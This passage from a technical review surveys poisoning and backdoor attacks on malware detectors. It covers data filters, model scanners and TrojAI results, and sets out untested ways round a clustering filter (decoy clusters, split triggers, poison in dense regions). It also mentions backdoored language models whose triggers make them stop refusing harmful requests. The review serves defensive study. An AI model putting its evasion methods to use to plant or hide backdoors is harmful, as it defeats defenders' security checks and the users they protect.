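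Isolation Forest looks for files that are easy to separate from the rest. It draws a small random sample, usually 256 files, and splits it using a random feature and a random threshold. It keeps splitting the parts until each file stands alone, repeats the process on many samples, and averages the number of splits h that each file needs. The score is

s = 2^(−h/c)

where c is the average number of splits for a sample of that size, about 10 for 256 files. A file that needs 10 splits scores about 0.5, and one that needs three scores about 0.8. Suppose 255 files in a sample have between one and five writable sections and one file has 41. A random threshold between 1 and 41 will isolate the odd file nine times out of ten. The small samples probably also explain why the poisoned files could not hide behind one another, as the tight clusters in the spam experiments did. A sample of 256 benign files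 contains only about five of them.

Severi and colleagues adapted spectral signatures, a method from image recognition, to file features. The method subtracts the average feature values from each file's, finds the direction in which the files vary most, and scores each file by how far it lies along that direction. The defender deletes the 15% with the highest scores. This works if the poisoned files create this main direction. When a share ε of the files lies at distance d from the others, it adds ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance. At ε = 2%, the poisoned files would have to lie about seven standard deviations away to add as much variance as a single feature has. Many features of ordinary software vary together, so the main direction usually has far more variance than that.

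The clustering filter used HDBSCAN, which groups files that lie in dense regions. Severi and colleagues expected the poisoned files to form a tight cluster, and set the minimum cluster size to 3,000 files. They computed a silhouette score for each file, (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is the file's average distance to the other files in its cluster and b is its average distance to files in the nearest other cluster. The filter deleted files from each cluster with a probability that depended on the cluster's score.

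The table shows results for two kinds of trigger. One uses the rarest values in the data, and the other, built with the combined strategy, uses values that already occur together in real benign files.

| Detector and trigger | Filter | Poisoned files deleted | Clean benign files deleted | Triggered malware caught, before and after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees, rarest values | Isolation Forest | 6,000 (100%) | 11,184 (4%) | 59%, 99% |
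| Trees, rarest values | Spectral signatures | 962 (16%) | 45,000 (15%) | 59%, 71% |
| Trees, rarest values | HDBSCAN | 3,825 (64%) | 102,251 (34%) | 59%, 74% |
| Trees, combined | Isolation Forest | 204 (3%) | 8,927 (3%) | 83%, 84% |
| Trees, combined | Spectral signatures | 328 (5%) | 45,000 (15%) | 83%, 79% |
| Trees, combined | HDBSCAN | 1,607 (27%) | 115,282 (38%) | 83%, 84% |
| Network, rarest values | Isolation Forest | 6,000 (100%) | 14,512 (5%) | 41%, over 99.9% |
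| Network, rarest values | Spectral signatures | 906 (15%) | 45,000 (15%) | 41%, 64% |
| Network, rarest values | HDBSCAN | 3,075 (51%) | 137,597 (46%) | 41%, 35% |
| Network, combined | Isolation Forest | 175 (3%) | 13,289 (4%) | 85%, 80% |
| Network, combined | Spectral signatures | 904 (15%) | 45,000 (15%) | 85%, 97% |
| Network, combined | HDBSCAN | 1,610 (27%) | 120,401 (40%) | 85%, 90% |

Deleting benign files at random would remove the same share of poisoned files as of clean ones. Isolation Forest did far better than that against the rare values, but no better against the combined strategy. Spectral signatures never clearly beat random deletion. HDBSCAN clearly beat it against the rare values on the trees, but also deleted a third of the benign data. Against the combined strategy, HDBSCAN deleted a larger share of the clean files than of the poisoned ones, which raised the share of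 poison among the remaining benign files from 2% to more than 2.3%. Severi and colleagues point out that benign software naturally contains many dense groups, which a filter can't easily distinguish from a group that an attacker made.

The last column can be misleading. After spectral filtering, the network caught 97% of the malware with the combined trigger, although five-sixths of the poison was still in its training data. Deleting 45,000 benign files may have made the network more likely to label any file malicious. Severi and colleagues reported no false positive rates for the filtered detectors, so the table doesn't show whether this happened.

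Isolation Forest depended on the reduction to 32 features. With the full feature set, it found about 1% of the poisoned Windows files, 12.5% of the poisoned PDFs and none of the poisoned Android apps. It chooses the feature for each split at random, so a split uses a trigger feature a quarter of the time if eight of the 32 features belong to the trigger, but less than 1% of the time if 17 of 2,351 do.

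Even a successful filter can delete useful clean files. The 11,184 clean files that Isolation Forest deleted were the unusual ones, and vendors find unusual harmless software hardest to cover. That may be why the same filter lowered accuracy on ordinary files in the PECAN experiments.

### Triggers made of ordinary values

The rare values and the combined strategy are two of the ways an attacker can choose the trigger's values. In 2026, Utomo and colleagues tested eight ways on the same trigger features, poisoning 1% of the data and running each experiment three times. The table covers the attacks on boosted trees in which the trigger was put into benign files resembling malware. "Found" is the share of poisoned files that Isolation Forest flagged.

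| How the attacker chose the values | Attack success, 2018 data | Found, 2018 data | Attack success, 2024 data | Found, 2024 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest in the data | 98% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Leaning benign, within a set range of frequency | 95% | 90% | 96% | 79% |
| 95th percentile of each feature | 94% | 6% | 93% | 29% |
| Little influence on the verdict, but seen together in real files | 79% | 1% | 99% | 10% |
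| Combined strategy from 2020 | 87% | 0% | 72% | 3% |
| Copied from typical benign files | 43% | 0% | 67% | 0% |

On the 2024 data, when the attacker switched from the rarest values to values that occur together in real files, attack success stayed at 99%, while the share of poison that the filter found fell from 100% to 10%. The switch is less reliable on the older data, where the success rate of 79% has a standard deviation of 19 points. Only the triggers copied from typical benign files became much less effective on both data sets.

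The other two filters showed the same pattern. HDBSCAN found 64% to 77% of the poison when the attacker used the rarest values or ones chosen for low influence alone, but 27% to 44% when the attacker used the 95th percentile or required the values to occur together. Spectral signatures found 59% to 98% in the first case and 1% to 10% in the second. They did much better against conspicuous triggers than they had in 2020, possibly because Utomo and colleagues rescaled the features first, which stops a feature with large numbers, such as file size, from setting the main direction.

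The settings also favoured the defender. Utomo and colleagues set Isolation Forest and the spectral filter to flag 2% of the files. That was exactly the share of poison among the benign files, because 1% of the training set was poisoned and half of the set was benign. A real defender would have to guess this figure.

Removing part of the poison does little good if the model can still learn the trigger from what remains. In the 2020 experiments that put no limits on which features the attacker could change, poisoning 0.25% of EMBER let 98% of triggered malware evade the tree-based classifier. A filter that finds 44% of the poison in a data set with 1% poisoning leaves 0.56%, more than twice the 0.25% used in those experiments.

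### Growing a clean set from the largest cluster

In 2024, Severi and colleagues proposed a filter that trains a model on data that is probably clean, then checks how badly the model fits each remaining group. The filter does not rely on the poisoned points looking strange.

They first showed that existing filters also fail on network traffic. They trained a neural network to recognise the Neris botnet using CTU-13, a public collection of botnet recordings. With 5% of the data poisoned (7,152 records), they deleted the 1,000 records that spectral signatures rated most suspicious. On average, 54 of these were poisoned, while random deletion would have removed about 50. SPECTRE, a variant that uses robust statistics, found 32 poisoned records among the first 400, compared with 20 expected by chance, but usually failed to finish when set to return more. Activation clustering, which sorts records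 into two groups by the network's internal activity, did not identify the poisoned records at any poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%.

In the new method, the defender first trains a decision tree on the data and keeps only the features that most reduce the tree's uncertainty about the label. The team kept four of about 1,100 features for network traffic and 16 for malware. An attacker who wants an effective trigger will probably use some of these features. Dropping the rest helps with clustering, which works poorly with hundreds of features because the points become too spread out.

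Next, the OPTICS algorithm clusters the points labelled benign. It grows each cluster outwards from a dense core and does not require the number of clusters to be set in advance. All the poisoned points share trigger values, so most should fall into a few clusters.

The defender then trains a model on the largest cluster and all the malicious training data, and computes the model's average loss on each of the other clusters. Since the points in these clusters are all labelled benign, the loss for a point is −ln(1 − p), where p is the model's predicted probability that the point is malicious. The defender adds the 5% of clusters with the lowest average loss to the clean set, retrains the model, and scores the remaining clusters again, repeating this until the clean set includes 80% of the clusters.

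Suppose the benign records form five clusters: web browsing, mail, name lookups, nightly backups and the poison. Web browsing is the largest, so the defender trains on it first. That model has an average loss of 0.1 on mail, 0.3 on name lookups, 1.2 on backups and 1.9 on the poison. The defender adds mail, retrains, adds name lookups, retrains, and adds backups. The clean set now holds four of the five clusters, all but the poison. A defender who had stopped at 60% of the clusters would also have left out the backups, and the detector might then raise an alarm every night when they run.

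This design exploits the property that makes poisoned files effective. They influence a model most when they look malicious without the trigger, and a clean model has the highest loss on those files.

The defender can discard the remaining clusters or patch them. Patching keeps the points but overwrites their most important features with values drawn at random from the clean set, which should destroy the trigger and preserve the rest of the data. The table compares the two options for boosted trees on CTU-13, with results averaged over five runs and two ways of choosing trigger features.

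| Poisoning rate | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, discarding | False positive rate, discarding | Attack success, patching | False positive rate, patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50.70% | 0.00% | 0.21% | 0.00% | 0.08% |
| 0.5% | 85.80% | 6.45% | 0.04% | 10.95% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 88.45% | 0.15% | 0.04% | 9.75% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 85.75% | 0.00% | 0.18% | 9.30% | 0.05% |
| 5% | 79.90% | 0.00% | 0.02% | 10.95% | 0.00% |

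Discarding removed the backdoor almost completely at most poisoning rates, while patching left about a tenth of the attacks working. When discarding harmed the detector's performance, patching did less damage. At 0.1% poisoning, patching cut the false positive rate from 0.21% to 0.08% and raised the F1 score from 86% to 91%. A machine that is active all day produces 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, so a false positive rate of 0.21% means about six false alarms per machine each day, and 0.04% means about one.

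The results for the neural network were much worse. At the same 80% threshold, between 11% and 32% of the poisoned samples ended up in the clean set, the false positive rate was 0.8% to 1.6%, and the F1 score was between 46% and 65%. A detector with these results would be hardly usable, regardless of the effect on the backdoor.

Severi and colleagues also tested a stealthier trigger, generated with a statistical model of normal traffic so that its features kept their usual relationships. When the classifier was a boosted-tree model, the filter missed between 31% and 65% of the poisoned data. They argue that the damage is limited because the trigger was built to be inconspicuous and is less effective even without filtering.

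The 2024 preprint also tested the method on malware. On EMBER with 4% of the data poisoned, it reduced attack success from 98.67% to 6.22%, with a false positive rate of about 2%. Patching failed on the malware data. A malware trigger can spread over many features, and a patch that misses some of them may leave enough for the model to learn. The 2% false positive rate is far above the 0.1% that many scanners need, but the filter did not cause all of it, since the unpoisoned trees in the 2020 study already flagged 1.1% of benign files. The version that Severi and colleagues presented at the IEEE Military Communications Conference in October 2025 covers only network traffic.

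### Untested ways around the clustering filter

The method needs no vetted data, but it assumes that triggers use important features, that the poison is not in the largest cluster, and that the malicious training data is clean. Severi and colleagues discuss four ways an informed attacker might respond and argue that each would be difficult, but they did not test any of them.

The simplest way to evade the defense is to build the trigger partly or entirely from less important features, so that the poisoned points no longer cluster together in the few features the defender examines. Severi and colleagues accept that this may work, but they expect it to weaken the attack because the model relies less on those features. They add that an attacker would struggle to find enough editable features outside the top ones, though this isn't obvious with only four of 1,100 features in use. An experiment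 is needed to measure how much less successful the attack would be.

An attacker could also place part of the poison inside the largest cluster, which the defender trusts from the start. In the 2025 version, Severi and colleagues call the success of such an attack uncertain and say that no existing attack actively aims for dense regions. But in 2020 they wrote that their combined strategy creates poisoned points in dense regions of legitimate files. Experiments by Utomo and colleagues also suggest that the attack could work, since triggers made from values that occur together in real files kept between 79% and 99% of their success. Neither study tested whether such points would end up in the largest cluster, but their findings are reason to take the attack more seriously than the 2025 version does.

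A third response is to add noise that the model fits even worse than the poison. The threshold depends on the number of clusters, so the attacker needs relatively few records. In the example with five clusters, two small decoy clusters would raise the total to seven, and the clean set would then take five of them, including the poison. With k original clusters, the attacker needs about k/4 decoys. If there were 100 clusters and OPTICS accepted clusters as small as 50 records, 25 decoys would take 1,250 records, less than 1% of the CTU-13 training set. Severi and colleagues consider this the easiest of the four responses to carry out but think it would change too much of the training data to go unnoticed.

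Using different triggers for different groups of poisoned points could have the same effect without any decoys. Severi and colleagues expect each trigger to become weaker as its share of the poison shrinks. In their results, a single trigger at 0.1% poisoning still worked on 51% of malicious records when there was no defence. An attacker with ten triggers at 0.1% each would therefore have ten moderately good backdoors, and enough clusters of poisoned points would fill the last 20% and push some of the poison into the clean set.

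The assumption that malicious data is clean is reasonable when an attacker wants to hide malware, because that poison has to be labeled benign. But an attacker could instead upload real malware that contains a pattern typical of a competitor's product. Antivirus engines would correctly label it malicious, and the filter would add it to the clean set without examining it, so the detector could learn to flag the competitor's harmless program. This would be a malware version of the focused attack on SpamBayes.

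### Filters that use noise or explanations

Nested training, the method in *Data Sanitization Approach to Mitigate Clean-Label Attacks Against Malware Detection Systems*, uses an ensemble to find poisoned files by their sensitivity to noise. If a model classifies a file as benign mainly because it has an exact combination of trigger values, small random changes to the features can reverse the classification. An ordinary benign file's classification depends on many features, so it should stay the same. The classification of a poisoned file that would seem benign without the trigger should also stay the same, but such a file does little to teach the model the backdoor.

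On EMBER, nested training raised the share of triggered malware that the detector caught from 3.42% to 93.2%. An unpoisoned classifier caught only 3.57% of triggered malware, so if the test files were similar, removing poison can't explain most of that gain. Something else in the procedure must have made the detector better at resisting evasion, perhaps the ensemble or the deletion of misleading benign files. The abstract gives no false positive rate, so part of the gain may also come from flagging more files of every kind. Severi and colleagues (2025) describe the approach as expensive.

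*Make Data Reliable* cleans malware data using model explanations, which attackers also use to choose their triggers. *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, by Yudin, Reddy and colleagues, studies intrusion detectors, which need retraining as users install new applications and new malware appears. A filter in that setting has to distinguish poisoned data from real changes in traffic. This is hard for any method, including the growing clean set, that treats unfamiliar data as suspicious.

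### Training a model to expose the poison

Some filters train a model normally on the poisoned data and then look for traces of the poison in the model. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, call this the post-hoc workflow and consider it a mistake, because the traces may be faint and an attacker can design the poison to suppress them. But once the attacker has supplied the data, the defender controls how it is used. Qi and colleagues therefore train a model solely to separate poisoned examples from clean ones, a method they call confusion training.

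The defender needs a small set of clean examples, and starts with a model trained normally on the suspect data. Training then continues on two batches at a time. One comes from the suspect data with its given labels. The other comes from the clean set, with labels that are deliberately wrong. The model minimises

[ℓ(suspect batch) + (λ − 1) · ℓ(mislabelled clean batch)] / λ

where ℓ is the ordinary training loss and λ is more than 2, so the wrong labels count for more than the given ones. If λ is 10, they count nine times as much. For a malware detector, the wrong label is always the opposite one.

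The wrong labels break the links between normal features and verdicts, so the model misclassifies most clean files. Because the clean set contains no triggers, the model keeps the link between the trigger and the benign label, and still predicts the given label for poisoned files. The defender deletes the files whose given labels the model still predicts, which is the reverse of a loss filter.

In practice the defender runs several rounds and drops the files with the highest loss after each one, since these are mostly clean. This raises the share of poisoned files in the remaining data, which helps the next round separate them from clean files. If 1% of the data is poisoned and each round removes half of the clean files and none of the poisoned ones, poisoned files make up about 24% of what remains after five rounds.

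Qi and colleagues tested the method mainly on images. They also tested it on EMBER, using the network and attacks from the 2020 study at a 1% poisoning rate.

| Attack on EMBER | Attack success before | Attack success after | Poisoned files found | Clean files deleted | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger in any features | 84.0% | 0% | 99.9% | 3.0% | 99.1%, 98.8% |
| Trigger in editable features only | 62.1% | 0% | 99.8% | 3.0% | 99.0%, 98.8% |
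| No poison | – | – | – | 4.0% | 99.1%, 98.7% |

These are the best figures for any filter on EMBER, but the test was probably easy. The attack succeeded 62% of the time with editable features, close to the 59% that the 2020 study found for the rarest values on this network and far from the 15% it found for the combined strategy. If Qi and colleagues used the rarest values, their filter removed poison that Isolation Forest had already removed completely without a clean set.

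Even with no poisoned data, the filter deleted 4% of the training set, about 24,000 of 600,000 files, and accuracy fell by 0.4 points. If the test set was balanced, the false positive rate could have risen by up to 0.8 points, but Qi and colleagues did not report how the errors divided between the two classes.

How well the method works depends on the size of the clean set and the network design. With 250 clean images instead of 2,000, it deleted up to 21% of the clean training data, although models trained on the rest still reached about 92% accuracy. It worked reliably with two of the four network designs tested and often failed with the other two. Vendors that use boosted trees could clean the data with a neural network and then train the trees on the result. Qi and colleagues showed that data cleaned with one image model can be used to train another, but they did not test this with trees.

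Qi and colleagues also looked for attacks that would defeat confusion training, again only on images. In one, the trigger's effect depends on the image's true class, so the model can't learn the backdoor separately from the normal task. Confusion training found 87% of that poison, and attack success after cleaning was 5.7%. Another attack uses a rotated image as the trigger, which adds no foreign pattern. Confusion training found 84% of that poison, and attack success after cleaning was 7.2%. They acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may exist.

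A malware attacker who knew about confusion training could look for a trigger that the clean set already contains. The combined strategy tends to produce such triggers. If 3,000 of EMBER's 300,000 benign training files already match the trigger, a clean set with 1,000 benign files will include about ten of them. Confusion training would repeatedly show the detector those ten files labelled as malicious, with extra weight, which could erase the link between the trigger and the benign label that the method uses to recognise poison. The poisoned files would then look clean and stay in the training data. The backdoor would be weaker, though, because the detector would already have learned from thousands of real files how to classify the pattern.

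## Scanning a finished Android malware detector for a backdoor

A bank or hospital that buys a malware detector gets only the finished model, so it can't filter the training data. Two methods from 2019 scan such a model for backdoors. Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that flips the model's verdicts, and Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD) trains a second model to recognise backdoored, or "Trojan", ones. Researchers later tried both on an Android malware detector with a backdoor that protected a single family of malware, and both missed it.

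A scanner gives each model a suspicion score. Researchers usually rate scanners by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect scanner has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The AUC is not a detection rate. If the scores of clean and backdoored models both followed bell curves of equal width, a scanner with an AUC of 0.92 would catch about 63% of backdoored models at a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. A scanner with an AUC of 0.55 would catch about 7%.

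### Searching for a pattern that flips verdicts

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, start from the idea that a backdoor gives a model a shortcut to one class. For each class t, the scanner looks for the smallest change that would move any input into that class. On images, it searches for a pattern Δ and a mask m that minimise

average loss of f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ) against class t, plus λ·Σ|m|

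where f is the model and x runs over some clean inputs. The mask is 1 where the pattern replaces the input and 0 where the input shows through. The second term penalises large masks. On a model that sorts traffic signs into 43 classes, most classes might need a pattern of about 150 pixels, while the attacker's target needs only 12. The scanner flags the class with the unusually small pattern.

The other 42 classes show what size is normal, but a model with only two classes has no such baseline. Neural Cleanse measures how unusual a size is by dividing its distance from the median by the median absolute deviation, which ANTIDOTE also uses for network traffic. With two sizes, the median lies halfway between them, so both are the same distance from it, and that distance is also the median absolute deviation. The ratio is therefore 1 for both classes, whether the sizes are 20 and 21 or 2 and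 200. Neural Cleanse multiplies the ratio by about 0.67 and raises an alarm only above 2, so it can never flag a two-class malware detector.

A defender could still compare how many features must be added to flip each class, but these numbers differ even in clean models. For *Jigsaw Puzzle*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) consulted the designers of Neural Cleanse and adapted its search to an Android detector with 10,000 yes-or-no features, allowing the search only to add features to an app. On clean models, adding 21 features was enough to make almost any malware look benign, and adding six or seven made almost any benign app look malicious. An average app in their data has about 50 features.

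Nobody had poisoned the models, so those 21 features are an evasion pattern rather than a backdoor. A scanner that treated every working pattern as a backdoor would flag every clean detector of this type. The smaller pattern also leads to the malicious class, whereas an attacker who wants to hide malware would target the benign one.

### Training a second model to recognise tampering

*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes MNTD, which trains a classifier to recognize models with backdoors without trying to find the trigger. The defender first trains many "shadow models" on a small set of clean data, half of them normally and half with backdoors that use randomly chosen triggers. The defender then sends the same set of queries to every shadow model and trains a meta-classifier to tell from the outputs which models have a backdoor. To scan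 a purchased detector, the defender sends it the same queries and passes its outputs to the meta-classifier. An optional step, query tuning, adjusts the queries during training to make the outputs as informative as possible.

The random triggers are meant to make the meta-classifier work on attacks it has not seen. Xu and colleagues also tested it against attackers who knew the scanning procedure and the meta-classifier's parameters. In their robust version, the defender picks part of the scanner at random when the scan runs and fine-tunes the rest, so the attacker can't prepare for it. This version kept an AUC of around 0.9 against these attackers.

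Having only two classes is less of a problem for MNTD because it doesn't compare classes, but having so few does reduce how much information each query gives. A malware detector returns one number, the probability that a file is malicious, while a ten-class model returns nine independent ones. Yang and colleagues needed a large set of 100 queries to get good results on Android data. They also followed advice from MNTD's designers and assumed that the attacker's target was always the benign class.

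Yang and colleagues first tested MNTD against the explanation-guided attack that Severi and colleagues published in 2020, which targets Windows malware detectors. They used the attack's stealthiest version, the combined strategy, with 17 editable features and 4% of the data poisoned. They trained 2,304 clean and 2,304 backdoored shadow models on 2% of the training data, then scanned 128 clean and 128 backdoored boosted-tree detectors. The average AUC over five runs was 0.919 with query tuning and 0.800 without it.

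That is a good result against a trigger that data filters could hardly find, though the scan relied on the defender knowing which 35 features an attacker could change.

### A backdoor that protects one malware family

The explanation-guided backdoor makes a detector let through any malware that carries the trigger. Yang and colleagues point out that malware authors have little reason to protect anyone's malware but their own. In their Jigsaw Puzzle attack, the trigger works only alongside traits that the attacker's own malware already shares, so the detector should still flag other malware that carries the trigger.

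The attack was tested on 134,759 benign and 14,775 malicious Android apps from January 2015 to October 2016, with the malicious apps drawn from 400 families. An app counted as benign if no antivirus engine on VirusTotal flagged it and as malicious if at least four did. The detector was a neural network with one hidden layer, trained on two-thirds of the apps. The attacker added the trigger to benign apps equal to 0.1% of the training set, or about 100 apps, without changing their correct labels.

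The table shows six of the ten malware families tested. The last column shows how often the same trigger accidentally protected other families' malware.

| Protected family | Apps in the family | Family's malware passed with the trigger | Other malware passed with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plankton | 34 | 98% | 18% |
| Mobisec | 48 | 98% | 23% |
| Cussul | 117 | 92% | 66% |
| Tencentprotect | 142 | 95% | 50% |
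| Leadbolt | 210 | 93% | 9% |
| Airpush | 1,021 | 74% | 12% |

The backdoored detector's F1 score on apps without the trigger was between 92.3% and 92.8%, close to the clean detector's 92.6%, and fewer than 0.1% of benign apps with the trigger raised a false alarm. The spill-over to other malware was much larger for some families. Cussul and Tencentprotect share many features with other malware, which made it hard to find a trigger that worked only for them. Airpush apps tend to have many malicious features, which the trigger often couldn't outweigh.

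These figures leave out malware that a clean detector already misses, but they may still include some evasion that doesn't depend on the backdoor. The Neural Cleanse experiment shows that about 20 well-chosen features can fool a clean detector, and the triggers here had between 17 and 47 features.

The attacker didn't need full knowledge of the detector. Yang and colleagues repeated the attack on Mobisec, Leadbolt and Tencentprotect with a substitute network of a different size, and the family's malware still evaded detection at least 90% of the time. With only a tenth of the training data, the attack succeeded 49% to 95% of the time. It still succeeded more than 88% of the time against a defender who had already collected and correctly labelled two-thirds of the family's apps.

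Putting the trigger into working apps made the attack only slightly less effective. The trigger was built from pieces of code taken from benign apps. These pieces could reproduce 2,171 of the 10,000 features. With the trigger added, 79% to 93% of the family's malware evaded the detector, as did 4% to 42% of other malware.

### Why the scans missed it

On the same Android data, Yang and colleagues compared Jigsaw Puzzle with an ordinary backdoor that protected any malware carrying the trigger. For each type, they tested how well MNTD could distinguish 256 clean detectors from 256 backdoored ones.

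| Backdoor | AUC without query tuning | AUC with query tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Protects any malware | 0.836 | 0.960 |
| Protects Mobisec only | 0.544 | 0.518 |
| Protects Leadbolt only | 0.557 | 0.545 |
| Protects Tencentprotect only | 0.508 | 0.533 |

MNTD did little better than guessing against all three selective backdoors. In tests with real apps, its highest AUC was 0.566. When the defender had the exact list of 2,171 features that the attacker could use, MNTD's AUC with query tuning was between 0.476 and 0.515.

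The most likely reason is that the backdoors in the shadow models, though their triggers vary, all work on any malware, so the meta-classifier learns how that kind of backdoor changes a model's answers. A selective backdoor changes the answers only when the trigger and the family's traits appear together, and randomly composed queries rarely contain both. The robust version of MNTD would not obviously help, because it hides the scanner's parameters from the attacker but still assumes that a backdoor works on any malware.

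Selectivity may not explain the whole result. Cussul's trigger was not very selective, since it let through 66% of other malware, yet Yang and colleagues report that MNTD missed that backdoor too. Their comparison also changed more than the type of backdoor. For the ordinary backdoor, the people who built MNTD's shadow models knew that the trigger used features typical of benign apps, and drew their random triggers from fewer than 100 such features. For Jigsaw Puzzle, they drew from all the features. The selective attacks also poisoned only 0.1% to 0.2% of the data, far less than the 4% in the Windows experiment. Testing MNTD on a general backdoor planted at 0.1%, with triggers drawn from all 10,000 features, would show how much each difference matters.

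Neural Cleanse failed, as its weakness with two classes would suggest. The smallest pattern that made malware look benign had 21 features in the clean detectors. It had 20 in the detector whose backdoor protected Leadbolt, and between 22 and 28 in the other two backdoored detectors. A buyer couldn't tell from the pattern's size which model was tampered with.

Two defences that don't scan the model also failed. STRIP checks an incoming file by mixing it with many clean ones, since a trigger should keep the verdict the same in every mixture. It reached an AUC of 0.80 against the ordinary backdoor but less than 0.49 against the selective ones. Activation clustering, which needs the training data, found no clear difference between clean and poisoned apps.

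Yang and colleagues suggest scanning for a backdoor in each malware family separately. If each of the 400 families needed 2,304 backdoored shadow models, the defender would have to train more than 900,000. Scanning only the 13 largest families, which account for 80% of the malware, would be more realistic but would miss a backdoor for a new family. The attacker could also divide a family into smaller groups and give each its own backdoor. Yang and colleagues also suggest removing features that are specific to one family, since Jigsaw Puzzle works best on families that stand out. They tested neither idea. An owner could instead skip the scan and try to remove any backdoor by fine-tuning on clean data.

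The experiments tested the attack on only one type of neural network. They used apps from 2015 and 2016 because AndroZoo, the source of the apps, lacks family names for newer malware. They don't show whether a selective backdoor would work as well in a boosted-tree detector for Windows.

### What the TrojAI programme found on malware models

The largest public effort to scan models for backdoors was TrojAI, run from 2020 by IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. The organisers trained many clean and backdoored models and kept some of them secret. Research teams submitted scanners, and NIST ran them on the secret models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes the results.

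Several rounds used security models. In December 2022 the models were small neural networks for detecting malicious PDFs, and in November 2023 they were detectors for Android malware. Two rounds in early 2024 used networks that detected botnet traffic by treating the first 784 bytes of a session as a small image. A round in August 2024 used MalConv to identify which packing tool a malware author had used. That task has several classes, and every file in it is malware.

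Of these rounds, Reese and colleagues give a detection score only for the Android one. Its detectors were trained on Drebin, a collection of 5,560 malicious and 123,453 benign apps from 2010 to 2012. The organisers planted clean-label backdoors with the strategies of Severi and colleagues, and limited the triggers to the app's manifest, the file that lists its permissions and hardware needs. In the organisers' own tests of several existing scanners while preparing the round, the best had an AUC of 0.87 overall, but only 0.62 against triggers made with the combined strategy.

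An attack from 2020 therefore came close to defeating the best available scanner, even though it didn't try to protect only one malware family. MNTD's AUC of 0.919 against the same strategy came from different models, a different scanner and different features, so the two figures don't conflict. They suggest that a scanner's score on Windows detectors is a poor guide to its score on Android ones. Reese and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the whole programme, in which methods that worked in one field often failed in another.

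NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* makes the training models from its Android round public, with a known share of them poisoned, so anyone can use them to test a scanner. A buyer who scans a single detector doesn't know what share of detectors on the market are backdoored. If few are, most alarms from a scanner with an AUC of 0.87 would be false.

Two general approaches did best across TrojAI. Trigger inversion, which reconstructs a trigger from the model as Neural Cleanse does, was arguably the more successful. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's parameters without running any inputs. It is much faster and does well on small models when the defender has clean models of the same kind for comparison. Many malware detectors are small, which suits weight analysis, but the method works best when the attacker has fine-tuned a known public model, because the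 defender can subtract the original and examine the difference. A malware vendor usually trains from scratch, so there is no original to subtract. Reese and colleagues also warn that a backdoor is harder to see in a network much larger than its task requires, since the spare parameters can absorb it.

### Backdoors that succeed only sometimes

Most scanners look for a strong, consistent effect, but an attacker may choose a weaker one. Riaz and Yu (2026), in *Low-ASR Backdoors*, studied image classifiers whose backdoors a malicious supplier had deliberately weakened. Neural Cleanse, STRIP and two newer scanners, FreeEagle and DeBackdoor, all caught the full-strength backdoors and missed the weakened ones. DeBackdoor, for example, searches for the most effective trigger and scores how well it works. On small colour photographs, the score was 0.91 for the full-strength backdoor, 0.16 for the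 weakened one and 0.11 for a clean model.

A malware author might accept a low success rate. If a trigger gives each version of a program a 20% chance of evading the detector, and the versions succeed independently, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is 89%. Similar versions would probably tend to pass or fail together, which would lower that figure.

Results from TrojAI are more mixed. Reese and colleagues ran existing scanners on backdoored models that the organisers had excluded from the competition because their triggers worked too rarely. On models that answer questions about a text, the median scanner's AUC fell by less than 0.05, even though most of the triggers were well under half as effective as the competition required. On large language models, four scanners had perfect scores against strong backdoors, but their results varied widely on 12 models with weaker ones,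 and the worst fell to roughly chance.

Jigsaw Puzzle's backdoor has a low success rate in any scan that tests a trigger on malware in general. Its trigger for the Leadbolt malware family works on 93% of Leadbolt apps, but these are only about 1.4% of the malware, and the trigger works on about 10% of the malware overall. Leadbolt's author therefore gets a reliable backdoor even though the trigger usually fails in the scan. Weakening the trigger for all malware would also lower its success rate in the scan, but would make it less useful to the attacker.

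### What trigger search can recover

A search for a backdoor trigger may find a pattern that works but isn't the attacker's. Such a pattern can still be enough to expose a backdoor in an image classifier, as Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) showed in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*. They made the model less sensitive to noise, then searched for image changes that altered its classifications. The altered images contained patches of colour that a person could cut out and use as new triggers, some of which worked as well as the original or better. The method also worked on a classifier with only two classes, pandas and airplanes, and it did not break clean classifiers.

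The method applies only to patch triggers and relies on a person noticing a suspicious patch. A person can't inspect a list of 21 Android features in the same way. Clean Android detectors also have patterns that work as triggers, so finding one does not show that anyone tampered with the model.

Researchers who study language models have the same difficulty. In a 2026 post about a benchmark of a few hundred backdoored models, Hughes, Xing and colleagues tried to recover triggers that made a model stop refusing harmful requests. A standard gradient-based search never found the planted trigger, only other phrases with the same effect, because the models were vulnerable to many such phrases. A scan that also measured curvature, meaning how sharply a word changes the model's reliance on the parameters responsible for refusing, recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time.

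Hughes and colleagues argue that a defender has to know the attacker's goal before searching, because models contain many harmless patterns that change their behaviour. The owner of a malware detector usually knows that the goal is a benign verdict, but still has to distinguish a planted pattern from the ordinary ones that evade any detector. In the language-model tests, the defender had access to the parameters and faced simple triggers, so 42% may be optimistic for more careful attacks.

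### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Scanners might improve, but under some conditions no efficient scanner can work. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that a malicious party who trains a model on someone else's behalf can backdoor it so that no efficient algorithm can tell it from a clean model noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

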